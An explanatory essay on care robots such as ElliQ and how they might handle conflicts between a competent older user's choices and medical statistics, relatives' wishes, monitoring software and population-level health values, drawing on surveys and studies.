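# Care robots: conflicts between a user's choices and decisions based on collective data

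## Care robots, the user's autonomy and collective data

A care robot helps a person, called its user, with daily living, health or company, at home or in a care home. Someone else, such as a daughter, a health insurer or the manager of a care home, may have bought the robot, set it up or asked to see its reports. Usually everybody wants the same thing from the robot. Sometimes, though, the user wants one thing while health statistics, expert advice or other people's wishes favour another, and a robot that works without constant supervision then needs a rule for what to do. Philosophers, roboticists and computer scientists have proposed several such rules and tested some of them.

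### A refused tablet

An older woman lives at home with a care robot. Her doctor has prescribed a tablet for high blood pressure, which she is meant to take every evening. Tonight the robot offers it and she says no.

She is competent to decide, or in legal terms, she has capacity. She understands what the tablet is for and what may happen if she goes without it, can weigh one against the other, and has made her answer clear. The case would be quite different if her capacity were in doubt. She may well have a reason she has not given, since some blood pressure tablets make people dizzy and others make them get up at night to use the toilet.

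The robot's software can draw on the user's refusal and on her record, which includes her prescription, her recent readings and which evenings she took the tablet. It also has, or can look up, figures on how often people of her age and condition suffer a stroke or a heart attack with and without treatment. Those figures describe other people, so they apply to her only to the extent that she resembles them.

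The robot could accept the refusal, or ask again in half an hour in case she was merely busy. It could try to persuade her by repeating what her doctor told her or, less scrupulously, by bringing up her grandchildren. It could message her daughter or her nurse. It could also withhold other help, such as fetching her book, until she swallows the tablet. Asking again leaves the decision with her. Messaging her daughter involves someone she did not invite, and withholding the book penalizes her for refusing.

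One missed dose usually does little harm, but the harm may be great if the user keeps missing doses for a year. The robot will apply the same rule to the hundredth refusal as to the first, so a response that seems harmless on one evening, such as a second reminder or a short note to the nurse, may seem quite different when it happens every night.

### Care robots in late 2026

Researchers define "care robot" differently. *Beyond the Metal Flesh* (Boch, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for social robots that assist or, in some cases, replace human caregivers of vulnerable people. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes both service robots, which fetch, carry, monitor and help people move, and socially assistive robots, which work mainly through conversation and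 encouragement. It notes that newer machines increasingly do both. The wider definition better suits the case of the woman who refuses her tablet, since a robot might remind her about the tablet, carry it to her, or do both.

The international safety standard, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers three types of "personal care robots" (mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers) but excludes robots that are medical devices. That exclusion may matter for a robot that handles medicines or assists a disabled user. Johnston (2022) points out in *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly* that some care robots could meet the definition of a medical device in Australian law. The standard deals with physical hazards such as collisions and offers little guidance on how to handle a user's refusal.

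ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is the best documented of the robots that older people already live with. It looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen, and has no arms. It starts conversations without a command, suggests exercises and reminds users to take their medicine. Intuition Robotics began selling it in 2022, and older adults now use it in thousands of American homes, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026). In March 2026, it became available to eligible people in Washington State through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

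People who live with a care robot routinely refuse its attention. In *Forget Gen Z*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed an 88-year-old widower who has had an ElliQ for about four years and likes it, but sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. Refusing medicine is more delicate because other people monitor whether it is taken. *ElliQ Connect*, Intuition Robotics' app for friends and relatives, lets a daughter suggest a medication reminder, which goes to her mother for approval. The daughter can then check the reminder's status and whether her mother is keeping up with her medicine. Health providers also have an interest in whether patients follow their treatment. ElliQ's page for prospective partners, *Turning trusted relationships into better health support*, advertises that the robot can help close "adherence gaps that drive avoidable utilization", meaning missed medicines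 and lapsed care plans that lead to avoidable treatment costs.

Intuition Robotics' chief executive told Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, that the robot works by negotiation, so a goal that a clinician or relative recommends takes effect only once the user agrees to it. The company's announcement of the Washington programme, *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026), is looser, and lists among the benefits for caregivers that they can "set personalized care goals". Even the stricter version leaves open how much the user has agreed to. If the woman agreed in January to a nightly reminder, her consent explains why the robot reminds her at all, but it does not follow that she agreed to a second and third reminder on an evening in June, or to her daughter hearing about it.

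Robots that move about and handle objects are at an earlier stage, at least in private homes. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid robot at the Shenzhen Nursing Home in southern China, where staff are on hand. It delivers necessities to residents' rooms, folds clothes and tidies tables, while other robots play chess or lead tai chi. In New Hampshire, a university laboratory is piloting a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in a disabled couple's apartment (ABC News, *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home*, 2026). Several times a day it rolls out to prompt the husband to exercise, eat, drink or take his medicine, and it asks him for a yes or a no before it starts an exercise video. Because he has dementia, his refusals raise questions that a competent user's would not.

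General-purpose humanoids are improving quickly but are still unreliable in an unfamiliar house. In September 2026, the American company Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole job. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%.

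Lifting a person is harder, and the robots that attempt it are prototypes. AIREC, a humanoid from Waseda University in Japan and several partners, has moved a dummy from a bed to a wheelchair in the laboratory without human help. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), the dummy weighed 15 kg, its wrists and knees were loosely tied to make it easier to handle, and the robot's shoulders are too weak for a person of around 50 kg or more. AIREC learned the movement in simulation and then replayed it "open loop", without using its sensors to correct it. The report adds that a real old person will not cooperate as obediently as a dummy. A two-armed machine did lift a grown man at a Beijing competition in August, and its developer gives its limit as 90 kg. He told the Beijing Daily that it too is still a prototype (北京日报, *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活*,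 2026).

So the robot most likely to be present today when someone in a private home refuses a tablet can talk and send messages but do little else. It could still carry out most of the responses in the case. It doesn't need arms to persuade the user or report the refusal, and it can withhold conversation or a video call as easily as a stronger robot can withhold a book.

How well care robots work for users is less certain than the marketing suggests. Carvalho and colleagues note that most studies are short and use small convenience samples, and that large randomised trials are scarce. In October 2026, UTMB was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with an ElliQ for about eight weeks, partly to learn what about the robot does not fit into their day. People do seem fairly willing to let a robot manage their medicines. In a survey of 235 adults, mostly from around Lisbon, Carvalho and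 colleagues found respondents more willing to accept a robot's help with housekeeping, shopping and medication than with bathing, dressing or using the toilet. Someone who accepts help with medication may still want to skip a dose.

### Autonomy, independence and paternalism

Autonomy is a person's authority and ability to run her own life by her own values. A robot can undermine either one separately. It overrides her authority if it hides a tablet in her soup. If it exaggerates her risk of a stroke, the decision is still formally hers, but she is less able to make it well. Answering her questions honestly improves that ability. Timetables are a milder case. Johnston suggests that a robot may suppress a user's autonomy simply by giving out medicines at fixed hours, and contrasts this with outright overriding, as when a robot stops an older person from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard.

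Independence means doing things without help, which is different from autonomy. A woman who cannot wash or dress herself has lost much of her independence, but she keeps her autonomy if she decides when she washes and what she wears. Another woman may do every household task unaided and still have little autonomy because a relative runs her days. The literature often blurs the two concepts. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on social robots. Its initial list of values placed independence from other people under autonomy, but freedom from being constrained or forced by the robot under "empowerment".

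The distinction between independence and autonomy matters here because the two can conflict when the woman refuses her tablet. A stroke could permanently end her independence, and makers and researchers commonly present care robots as a way of keeping older people independent. A robot that wore her down every evening until she took the tablet might serve that aim well, but it would undermine her autonomy.

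Engineers use the word in a third sense. They call a robot "autonomous" if it operates without a human controlling it, whether or not it respects its user's autonomy. "Unsupervised" is a clearer term for such a robot. The two ideas meet when people delegate decisions to machines. Boch and colleagues explain that in medical ethics autonomy means respect for persons, including their freedom to make decisions about their own bodies, while in the ethics of AI it means a balance between the decisions people keep and those they delegate to machines. For example, the woman may rely on the robot to remember her tablet but still decide for herself whether to take it.

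Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, against her will, for her own good. All three conditions must hold. A robot that alerts the user's daughter purely to stop the daughter worrying may wrong the user, but it is not paternalistic, because the alert is meant to benefit someone else. Philosophers, following Joel Feinberg, distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes only where the choice may not be fully the person's own, because she is misinformed, confused or under pressure, and only for long enough to find out or to correct the problem. Hard paternalism interferes even when she knows what she is doing. In Johnston's example, stopping the user because she has not noticed a cracked chair leg is soft paternalism. If she knows about the crack and wants to climb up anyway, holding her back is hard paternalism.

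"Soft" here describes the chooser's state, not the gentleness of the intervention. Giving a woman nine friendly reminders after she has understood and refused is a mild form of hard paternalism. Checking once that she knows which tablet she is refusing is soft paternalism, if it counts as interference at all. Since the woman in the case is competent, soft paternalism justifies very little further intervention by the robot after that check.

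### What "collective" can mean

Collective data weighs against her refusal. This is information drawn from many people: statistics, survey answers, expert opinions and the material on which developers train AI models. A collective judgement is a conclusion about what the robot should do, based on such data or on other people's interests. The word "collective" covers three different things here, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

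Collective data can mean evidence about many people, such as a trial in which patients on a drug had fewer strokes than patients without it. If a user is enough like the patients in the trial, she should base her expectations on this evidence, but it doesn't determine how much she should mind the outcome.

Collective data can mean the opinions of many people, such as survey results in which most respondents say that a robot should insist. These opinions matter in setting rules that everyone must live under, because everyone then has a claim to be heard, but they matter much less when a choice mainly affects one person's own body.

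It can also mean the interests of other people. Her daughter, for example, might have to give up work to nurse her after a stroke. People who stand to lose from a choice have a claim to be considered, and the more they could lose, the stronger the claim. It is fairly weak if she skips one blood pressure tablet and much stronger if she leaves a gas ring on in a block of flats.

Expert advice can include both evidence and opinion. A cardiologist who tells the woman that the tablet lowers the risk of stroke is reporting evidence. If he adds that she ought to take it, he is also weighing her dizziness against that risk, and his training gives him no special authority on that question. Evidence and opinion are harder to separate in AI models that plan a robot's actions, because their training data mixes facts about health with opinions about how people should behave. If a designer combines all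 of it into a single score and lets the robot act on that score, the designer can't tell afterwards whether the robot overrode the woman's choice because of a fact about strokes or because most people would have chosen differently.

### The four principles of medical ethics

Many proposals for care robots build on four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in their 1979 textbook. Autonomy requires respecting a patient's decisions. Beneficence is the duty to promote her welfare, and non-maleficence is the duty not to harm her. Justice requires distributing care and its results fairly. Boch and colleagues add a fifth principle for care robots, explainability, so that a patient can learn what a recommendation about her health is based on.

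In the case of the tablet, beneficence favours persuading her, while autonomy favours leaving her alone. Non-maleficence supports both, since a stroke would harm her and so would being nagged or punished in her own home. Justice is relevant if a nurse who answers the robot's alert has to leave another patient waiting. The principles are not ranked, and Boch and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians sometimes have to choose between them, mentioning triage and patients whose wishes are unclear. Her wishes are clear, and it is settled in medical ethics that a competent patient decides whether to take a tablet. Medical ethics offers less guidance on whether a robot in her home may ask again at nine o'clock or tell her daughter.

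## How a user's choice comes into conflict with collective judgement

A user who refuses her medication goes against medical advice. Her choices can also conflict with the wishes of relatives who want to know what the robot has recorded, with software that treats her habits as abnormal, and with the interests of people who need the robot's time or would gain from her data. These conflicts need different answers because the reasons for opposing her choice differ. Medical advice concerns her own good, while a neighbour who complains about her cigarette smoke is protecting himself.

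### Rejecting advice about health or safety

For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed 23 people at a Swiss nursing home about a planned robot that would find a resident, remind her of a therapy session and walk with her to the therapy room. Five were residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Interviewers first asked what mattered at each step, with and without a robot. They then asked people to pick the three most important values for each task from 14 cards, which named values such as privacy and safety. The researchers also ran two focus groups, one mainly of staff and one of three residents with a caregiver, and showed the residents a real robot.

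Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders wanted the robot to try to motivate a resident who declines therapy before accepting the refusal. Residents did not ask for this. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, then judge from the resident's manner whether another sentence or two is worthwhile. The therapist doubted that a robot could pick up such nuances. But every group agreed that the final decision belongs to the resident. Zhong and Schmiedel therefore suggest that the robot explain the benefits of therapy, accept a refusal, and notify staff so that they can step in if necessary.

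This compromise depends heavily on the notification. In a nursing home, the therapist will notice an absence even if the robot doesn't report it. In a private home, perhaps nobody will know that the woman has refused her tablet unless the robot tells them. If a nurse then calls to persuade her, the robot has accepted her refusal but left the persuading to the nurse.

Some Swiss residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone. One was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. Caregivers feared falls, and one said that in some situations safety has to come first. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot negotiate, let the resident go if she insists, and tell staff that she is on her way. They acknowledge that it is harder to decide what the robot should do when a resident's judgement is impaired.

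Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, give staff more control. They observed and interviewed seven caregivers at one facility in the American Midwest, but did not interview any residents. All but one of the caregivers who discussed commanding the robot wanted it to follow a hierarchy of authority. One of the researchers' examples is a resident who hesitates to take her medication. In another, a diabetic resident asks the robot for candy, and they propose that the robot tell the resident it has to check with a caregiver, then ask the caregiver what to do.

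The resident who refuses medication wants the robot to leave her alone, whereas the one who wants candy needs its help. Declining to help someone usually interferes with her less than forcing something on her, so the robot may have more latitude to refuse to bring candy than to impose medication. That difference shrinks if the resident who wants candy can't walk to the kitchen, because the robot's refusal then keeps the candy from her as effectively as locking it away would.

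Advice about safety may also rest on a value that the user doesn't share. Berridge, Chan and Choi (2019), in *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values*, interviewed 41 residents, relatives and staff in six American apartment buildings for older people on low incomes. The buildings offered QuietCare, a set of motion sensors that alerts a call centre when something seems wrong. Its designers assumed that a severely ill person wants help early. Some residents born in China and Korea weren't sure they wanted that help, and said, "When the time comes, I am ready." Better evidence that the sensors bring help quickly would not have resolved their doubt.

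### Who sees what the robot records

In the Swiss nursing home, everyone wanted the robot to make conversation that suited the resident, which might require personal information. Relatives did not want it to have information about the family, and one therapist did not want it to have health information either. A bystander said she would accept a robot that remembered what she had told it, but not one that already had her address because someone else had entered it. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot talk about current events, touch on personal matters only if the resident raises them, and change the subject when sensitive ones come up. The resident gives up little under this arrangement, because the robot doesn't need a detailed record of her life to chat pleasantly on the way to therapy.

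Privacy is harder to reconcile with the staff's wish to work together. Caregivers and therapists wanted the robot to report on a resident's condition when it dropped her off or picked her up. One resident, pointing to the card marked "trust", was convinced that anything he told the robot would remain confidential. Caregivers generally agreed about confidentiality but made an exception for a resident's physical and psychological condition, which may be what she most wants to keep private. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot ask for a resident's consent before telling staff she is unwell.

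The recommendation that the robot ask before sharing health information fits poorly with the advice on therapy, which has the robot report a refusal without asking. If the woman refuses a tablet, her refusal is also health information. The robot would message the nurse under the advice on therapy, but under the advice on health information it would ask the woman's permission first.

Engineers can sometimes reduce a conflict over privacy. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which Kim and colleagues presented medical staff and caregivers with a case where an older person wants a robot to stop filming in the bathroom, where it uses its camera to detect falls. Medical staff wanted to respect the request at once, out of concern for the person's dignity, but caregivers thought they needed the observation to do their job. The findings informed the design of software that analyses the movement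 of a person's joints instead of storing the camera's pictures. This helps users who worry about the pictures, but not those who want no camera in the bathroom.

In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) describe the robot as a fourth member of a "conflict-rife care triad" made up of the older person, her paid carers, and the relatives or friends who provide unpaid care. Focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands discussed Louis, an invented 75-year-old who often falls, usually gets up by himself, and doesn't let his robot alert his family. After one fall he could not get up for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to provide extra care. His family now wants to reprogram the robot to report his falls.

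The family has an interest in knowing, since they do the extra work, but it isn't obvious who should speak for them. Louis's daughters-in-law had taken away his walking sticks to make him use a frame, and most participants thought they should have consulted a professional first. Several wanted his sons to make the decisions, even though his daughters-in-law did much of the caring. Carers can also disagree with one another. Jenkins and Draper imagine a relative who gives an older person an alcoholic drink to stop him complaining, and a robot that reports the drink to the professionals. One professional feared that somebody could program the robot to turn against her or him.

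The older participants were the most willing to let the robot pass health information to professionals, although a few called such monitoring unethical or "Big Brother-ish". Relatives, however, may learn less than before. If the robot's records are confidential, a daughter who used to notice how often her mother got out of her chair may learn less about it once the robot keeps count. Jenkins and Draper worry that relatives who feel displaced may resent the robot and withdraw their help. They suggest that the user decide in advance what happens to her information and review that decision from time to time. She might let the nurse see the record only when they are together. The woman in the case could agree to go through her missed tablets with her nurse once a month without telling her daughter about them.

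A record can change what a user does even if nobody acts on it. A client of Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to older people, told Berridge (2021) about being afraid to do anything, such as going to the refrigerator for something that was supposed to be off limits. Someone who expects others to see the record may give up the snack without being told to.

### When software treats a habit as abnormal

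Monitoring software often checks for departures from usual behaviour, so what it flags depends on whose behaviour defines "usual". QuietCare compares a resident with her own earlier pattern. *Location-based Activity Behavior Deviation Detection for Nursing Home using IoT Devices* (Lau, Koh and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built for a Singapore nursing home that also compares each resident with the others. The system uses location tags and receivers rather than a robot, but a robot could apply the same method.

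The researchers analysed six months of movements by fifty residents. The software divided each day into 288 five-minute slots and found where each resident most often was in each slot, which became her individual norm. It then sorted residents with similar patterns into five groups and calculated a norm for each group for each day, because the home's activities varied from day to day. A resident's final norm followed her own pattern early and late in the day, and her group's pattern during the hours of shared activity. Being anywhere else counted as a deviation.

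A resident who deviated often enough received a label: "sleep irregularity", "awake irregularity" or "private visiting". The researchers set the thresholds from the spread of deviations across residents, so other people's habits again affected the result. "Private visiting" meant that she went to another resident's room when the norm was for her to be elsewhere. The label applied if these visits exceeded about 5% of her recorded time in the main group-activity period, or just over 1% of her morning.

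More than half of the residents received at least one label. One of these residents had missed the group activity on a few days and gone to a private area instead. Lau and colleagues suggest that this resident was either socialising or avoiding the activity, and both sound like ordinary choices. The researchers had no independent record of what residents were doing, so they could not check the system's accuracy. More accurate sensors would solve only part of the problem, because even a perfect record of a visit to a friend doesn't show that anything is wrong.

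Comparing a user only with her own routine avoids holding her to her neighbours' habits, but it can still flag trivial changes. *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (2025) describes a system that turns each person's needs and preferences into logical rules and checks sensor data against them. In a trial with data from two people living independently, the system raised an alert when one of them took medicine a few minutes late. The researchers considered relaxing the timing but noted that punctuality might be essential for medicine. A personal norm can also go out of date, for example when a woman decides to stop taking her evening tablet because it makes her dizzy.

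There is some evidence that flagging unusual behaviour helps. Patel and Gunnarsson (2012), in *A Passive Monitoring System in Assisted Living Facilities*, compared two similar facilities over 12 months and found significantly fewer falls per week in the one that used QuietCare, a GE Healthcare monitoring system. Patel worked for GE Healthcare. Because the study covered only two facilities, some other difference between them could also explain the result.

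False alarms can do considerable harm. After one, an emergency crew broke down the door of a QuietCare user who was out, and the building's superintendent told her to pay for it. She was still upset two years later. Berridge and colleagues found that residents born in China and Korea gave up the system at the highest rate, largely because false alarms disturbed their children, although social workers said the children had not complained. Many of these residents had accepted the sensors mainly to please their social worker, so their original consent was weak evidence of what they wanted.

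One modest remedy is to let users adjust how sensitive the alerts are, as *Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place* recommends, since some people prefer more routine than others. Users then have a say in how unusual their day must be before the system alerts anyone.

### Other people's claims on the robot, the staff and the data

In a care home, residents may have to share a robot. One Swiss resident thought it fairer for the robot to help others during her therapy than to wait for her outside. Stegner and Mutlu saw residents wait, sometimes halfway through getting ready for bed, while a caregiver attended to someone else. Caregivers put urgent needs such as using the toilet ahead of requests for iced water, although one said of residents that "small things are super important to them".

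A robot shared by several residents would have to queue their requests. One resident may want it to stay and talk while another needs help to reach the toilet. Sending it to the second resident isn't paternalistic, but the first can still object that the queue is unfair. If the robot always serves the most urgent request, a resident whose requests are never urgent may wait all day.

The interests of staff also matter. In *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*, night staff describe using cameras to decide whom to help first and whom to leave undisturbed. Residents lose some privacy but may sleep better. In the Swiss home, if a resident walks back alone and staff have to search for her, other residents may get less care. Her choice therefore raises a question of fairness to them as well as of her own safety.

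Restricting a user's choices to save staff time makes sense only if it does save time. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four types of robot. Participants often welcomed the prospect of a lighter workload. But one pointed out that somebody would still have to watch a robot while it moved a patient into bed, so staff might not get more done.

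Future users could also benefit from a present user's data. *Long-term Detection System for Six Kinds of Abnormal Behavior of the Elderly* (2024) describes software that detects problems such as forgetting to turn off appliances or becoming housebound. Its designers trained it on simulated households, noting that real data from people's homes is hard to collect. The woman's records might improve a later version, but if she keeps them private, future users miss a possible benefit and are no worse off than before. Their claim is weaker than that of someone she would injure, and developers can meet it by asking for volunteers.

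### A smoker in a shared building

Suppose a competent user smokes in her flat and asks her robot to bring her cigarettes and a lighter. Her doctor wants her to stop for her own sake, and her neighbours because the smoke reaches them. Both objections may rest on the same medical research, but they justify different responses.

She can accept the risk to her own lungs, because she will suffer most of the harm and is best placed to judge how much the pleasure is worth to her. But her autonomy doesn't entitle her to accept the risk on behalf of the man next door. John Stuart Mill drew this line in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that preventing harm to others can justify coercing a person, but that the person's own good cannot.

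So the statistics on lung disease both inform her decision about her own health and provide evidence of a harm to her neighbours that may justify limiting what she does. Other residents' opinions now count too, since they all have to live with whatever smoking rule the building adopts.

The robot should restrict her smoking only as much as is needed to protect her neighbours. If she agrees to smoke outside, well away from other people's windows, they no longer have a reason to object, and it would be paternalistic for the robot to keep refusing to hand over the cigarettes. Protecting the neighbours could justify refusing to bring a lighter indoors, especially if somebody nearby uses oxygen, as some residents did in the facility Stegner and Mutlu studied, but it would not justify telling her doctor how many cigarettes she smokes.

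One objection is that people rarely harm only themselves. If the woman who refuses her tablet has a stroke, her daughter may have to look after her and an insurer will have to pay. If every such burden counted as harm to others, a robot could override almost any unhealthy choice.

Jenkins and Draper accept part of this argument. Louis also plays poker online, and his family wants the robot to stop him. Some participants thought his gambling was his own business, and professionals usually agreed as long as he had mental capacity. A few suspected his family of protecting their inheritance. But some older participants sided with the children, as "the ones who have to pick up the pieces". Jenkins and Draper conclude that a fairly trivial interest, such as gambling for fun, should give way to a carer's interest in not inheriting debts. Their principle is reasonable, but the example is weaker than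 it looks because heirs in many countries can avoid taking on a parent's debts.

It matters whether other people can protect themselves without taking over the user's decision. The man next door can't, because he has to breathe. Louis's children can tell him that they will stop caring for him if he ignores their concerns, as one Dutch professional suggested. This would be painful to say, and many children would feel unable to say it, but it lets Louis choose, knowing that he may lose their care.

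The daughter of the woman who refuses her tablet is in a similar position. Any burden on her would come later and would depend partly on her own decision to provide care. She has good reason to share her fears with her mother, who has good reason to listen. If her mother keeps refusing, the daughter can still limit the help she gives, whereas the smoker's neighbour has no similar option.

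## What data about many people can tell a robot about one user

The statistics on strokes help predict what is likely to happen if the woman keeps refusing her tablet, but they don't determine how much she should mind that outcome. Separating these two questions can reverse a recommendation even when everyone accepts the figures.

### The chance of a stroke and how much it matters

Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking the tablet every evening for a year cuts a user's chance of a stroke by one percentage point, and that a stroke reduces her well-being by 100 units. The tablet's expected benefit is then 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit a year. Side effects reduce the average user's well-being by 0.5 units a year, so she is better off taking it. But this user loses 2 units to side effects, perhaps because she is afraid to walk to the shops when she feels dizzy, and the tablet leaves her worse off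 overall.

Both women accept the same statistic about strokes but disagree about how bad the side effects are. A drug trial couldn't show that either is mistaken, because it can measure how many people get dizzy but not how much dizziness matters to each woman. For the woman who minds the side effects more, the tablet would become worth taking if it cut the chance of a stroke by more than 0.02, or if she thought a stroke worse than 200 units. She can learn from medical research whether the first condition holds, but only she can judge the second. A robot that uses only the averages would weigh a benefit of 1 against a harm of 0.5 and recommend the tablet to every user.

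Even a yearly figure for one user's side effects would not apply equally to every evening. A user whose tablet makes her need the toilet might be glad to take it most of the time but sensibly skip it before a long coach journey.

Designers can easily substitute other people's values for the user's without noticing. For *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) asked 22 caregivers and 25 medical workers about Mr K, who refuses his lunchtime tablet because it makes him sleepy. Both groups opposed having the robot give up at once. The researchers based the ethical settings of their robot, Dori, on the caregivers' judgements. They also assumed throughout that an older person's goals would be the same as the family's, which removes the disagreement that makes Mr K's case difficult.

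### Disability weights

Some value judgements, such as disability weights, can look like medical data because they are presented in tables with decimal places. A disability weight expresses how severe a condition is on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Public health agencies use these weights to measure the burden of disease. For example, someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.3 counts as having lost three years of healthy life. At least one survey about how robots should behave has also used disability weights.

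Disability weights come from people's judgements. According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (2026), the first global set, in the 1990s, relied on a panel of health professionals, mostly from rich countries, who judged 22 conditions and placed the rest by analogy. Researchers later turned to the general public, partly because governments use the results to set priorities for everyone. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (2015) notes that studies comparing experts with the public found significantly different weights.

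Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, show how the newer method works. They surveyed 3,994 people online. Each respondent read short descriptions of 18 pairs of imaginary people with different health problems and chose the healthier person in each pair. The researchers then used a statistical model to rank the conditions and estimate the distances between them. Because these comparisons don't show how close any condition is to death, they fitted their results to the 0-to-1 scale of an earlier international study.

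The resulting weights for the long-term effects of a stroke were 0.013 if mild, 0.103 if moderate and 0.327 if severe. The weight for vertigo and balance disorders was 0.089, so a year of vertigo is rated nearly as bad as a year with the moderate effects of a stroke. But that category covers conditions such as Ménière's disease, which are probably worse than the light-headedness that a tablet causes. A robot that looked up the woman's dizziness in such a table could reach quite different conclusions depending on which description its designers had matched to her symptoms.

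Some results reflect the wording of the descriptions as much as the illness. Respondents rated severe dementia (0.266) as slightly less bad than moderate dementia (0.293), and Haagsma and Charalampous conclude that the descriptions need improvement. Individual answers were also not very stable, since people who saw the same pair of conditions twice chose the same one only about 74% of the time.

Haagsma and Charalampous found that men and women, younger and older respondents, and people with and without chronic illness ranked the conditions almost identically on average, and concluded that these characteristics had no influence on the valuations. This is reassuring for a health ministry, but two groups can have the same average even if the people within each disagree sharply. The survey also excluded anyone over 75, which left out many of the people most likely to live with a care robot.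 Countries differed more. Of the 140 conditions covered by both this Dutch study and an earlier European one, 76 had a Dutch weight outside the European study's uncertainty range.

Researchers have to work out each person's values separately to see the differences that an average conceals. Schneider, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, did this for 874 people. Respondents rated the importance of mobility, self-care, usual activities, freedom from pain and freedom from anxiety or depression. They also compared poor health with being dead. About 61% thought the worst possible health state was worse than death. Age, sex, income, education, religion, having children and experience of illness together explained only about 8% of the differences between people's values. A robot with all these facts about the woman could therefore still infer little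 about what mattered to her. Only 3% of the sample was 70 or over, so the 8% figure could be different for people of her age.

In a smaller survey, reported in *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) calculated how each of 60 people valued different states of health. The respondents fell into two large groups. One group gave fairly high values even to very poor health, while the other rated many of the same conditions as worse than death. The average fell between the groups and closely matched only one respondent.

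An average can be useful for dividing a health budget, because the budget has to serve both groups at once, but a decision about one woman's tablet doesn't require that compromise. In *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets*, Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput (2026) propose that doctors help patients state their own values during a consultation and use those to compare treatments. The patient may also see the national average, as long as nobody implies she should share it. Their tool is a prototype awaiting a clinical trial. The online survey that inspired it took British respondents about nine minutes, so a robot could plausibly ask similar questions over a few conversations. The robot should treat the answers as a rough guide, because the values Schneider and colleagues calculated for each person correctly predicted only 78% of that person's later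 choices between health states.

### One user, many groups

Probabilities depend on the group to which the robot assigns the user. The woman belongs to several groups: women over 75, people with high blood pressure, people who often skip tablets and, say, people who walk every day. Each group has a different rate of stroke. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem, where the reference class is the group whose rate someone uses to estimate an individual's risk.

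An 11% risk means that about 11 of 100 people with the same recorded risk factors will fall ill, as *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* (2014) points out. The more facts a robot takes into account about a user, the fewer people match her, and if it uses everything it knows, the group contains only her, as Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein explain in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). The robot must therefore ignore some of her characteristics, and its estimate will depend on which ones.

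Philosophers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. Some regard it as a flaw only in theories that define probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rival theories also have versions of it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that there isn't really a problem, since probabilities are predictions made by models, and different models can be expected to make different predictions. That may answer the philosophical question, but a robot's maker still has to choose a model.

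The choice can make a large practical difference. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 3.8 million patients in England to build several models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. The first model used the same information as QRISK2, the risk calculator English family doctors used at the time. Later models added more illnesses and medicines, the calendar year and the patient's region, and the last one also filled in missing measurements differently.

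Among women to whom the first model gave a risk of 9–10%, the last model's estimates ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%, excluding the most extreme 5%. English guidelines recommended considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, at 10%, so the same woman could fall well below the threshold or well above it. Yet the models performed almost equally on standard measures of accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all of them scored 0.86 or 0.87 at ranking who would fall ill sooner. A maker who tested them only on large groups would have had little reason to prefer one to another.

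The calendar year made the most difference. Heart disease and stroke became less common over the study period, so a model that left out the date tended to overestimate recent patients' risk. Developers can correct for the date more easily than for diet or exercise, which the woman knows about but the records did not contain.

Roth and colleagues prove that if two models differ substantially about many people, developers can use the disagreement to improve at least one of them. The developers find a large group for whom one model consistently predicts a higher risk than the other, then check how many people in that group fell ill. At least one model must be wrong about the group's average, so they correct it and repeat until the models agree about almost everyone. The proof doesn't guarantee that the resulting predictions are true, and it requires both sides to accept the same data.

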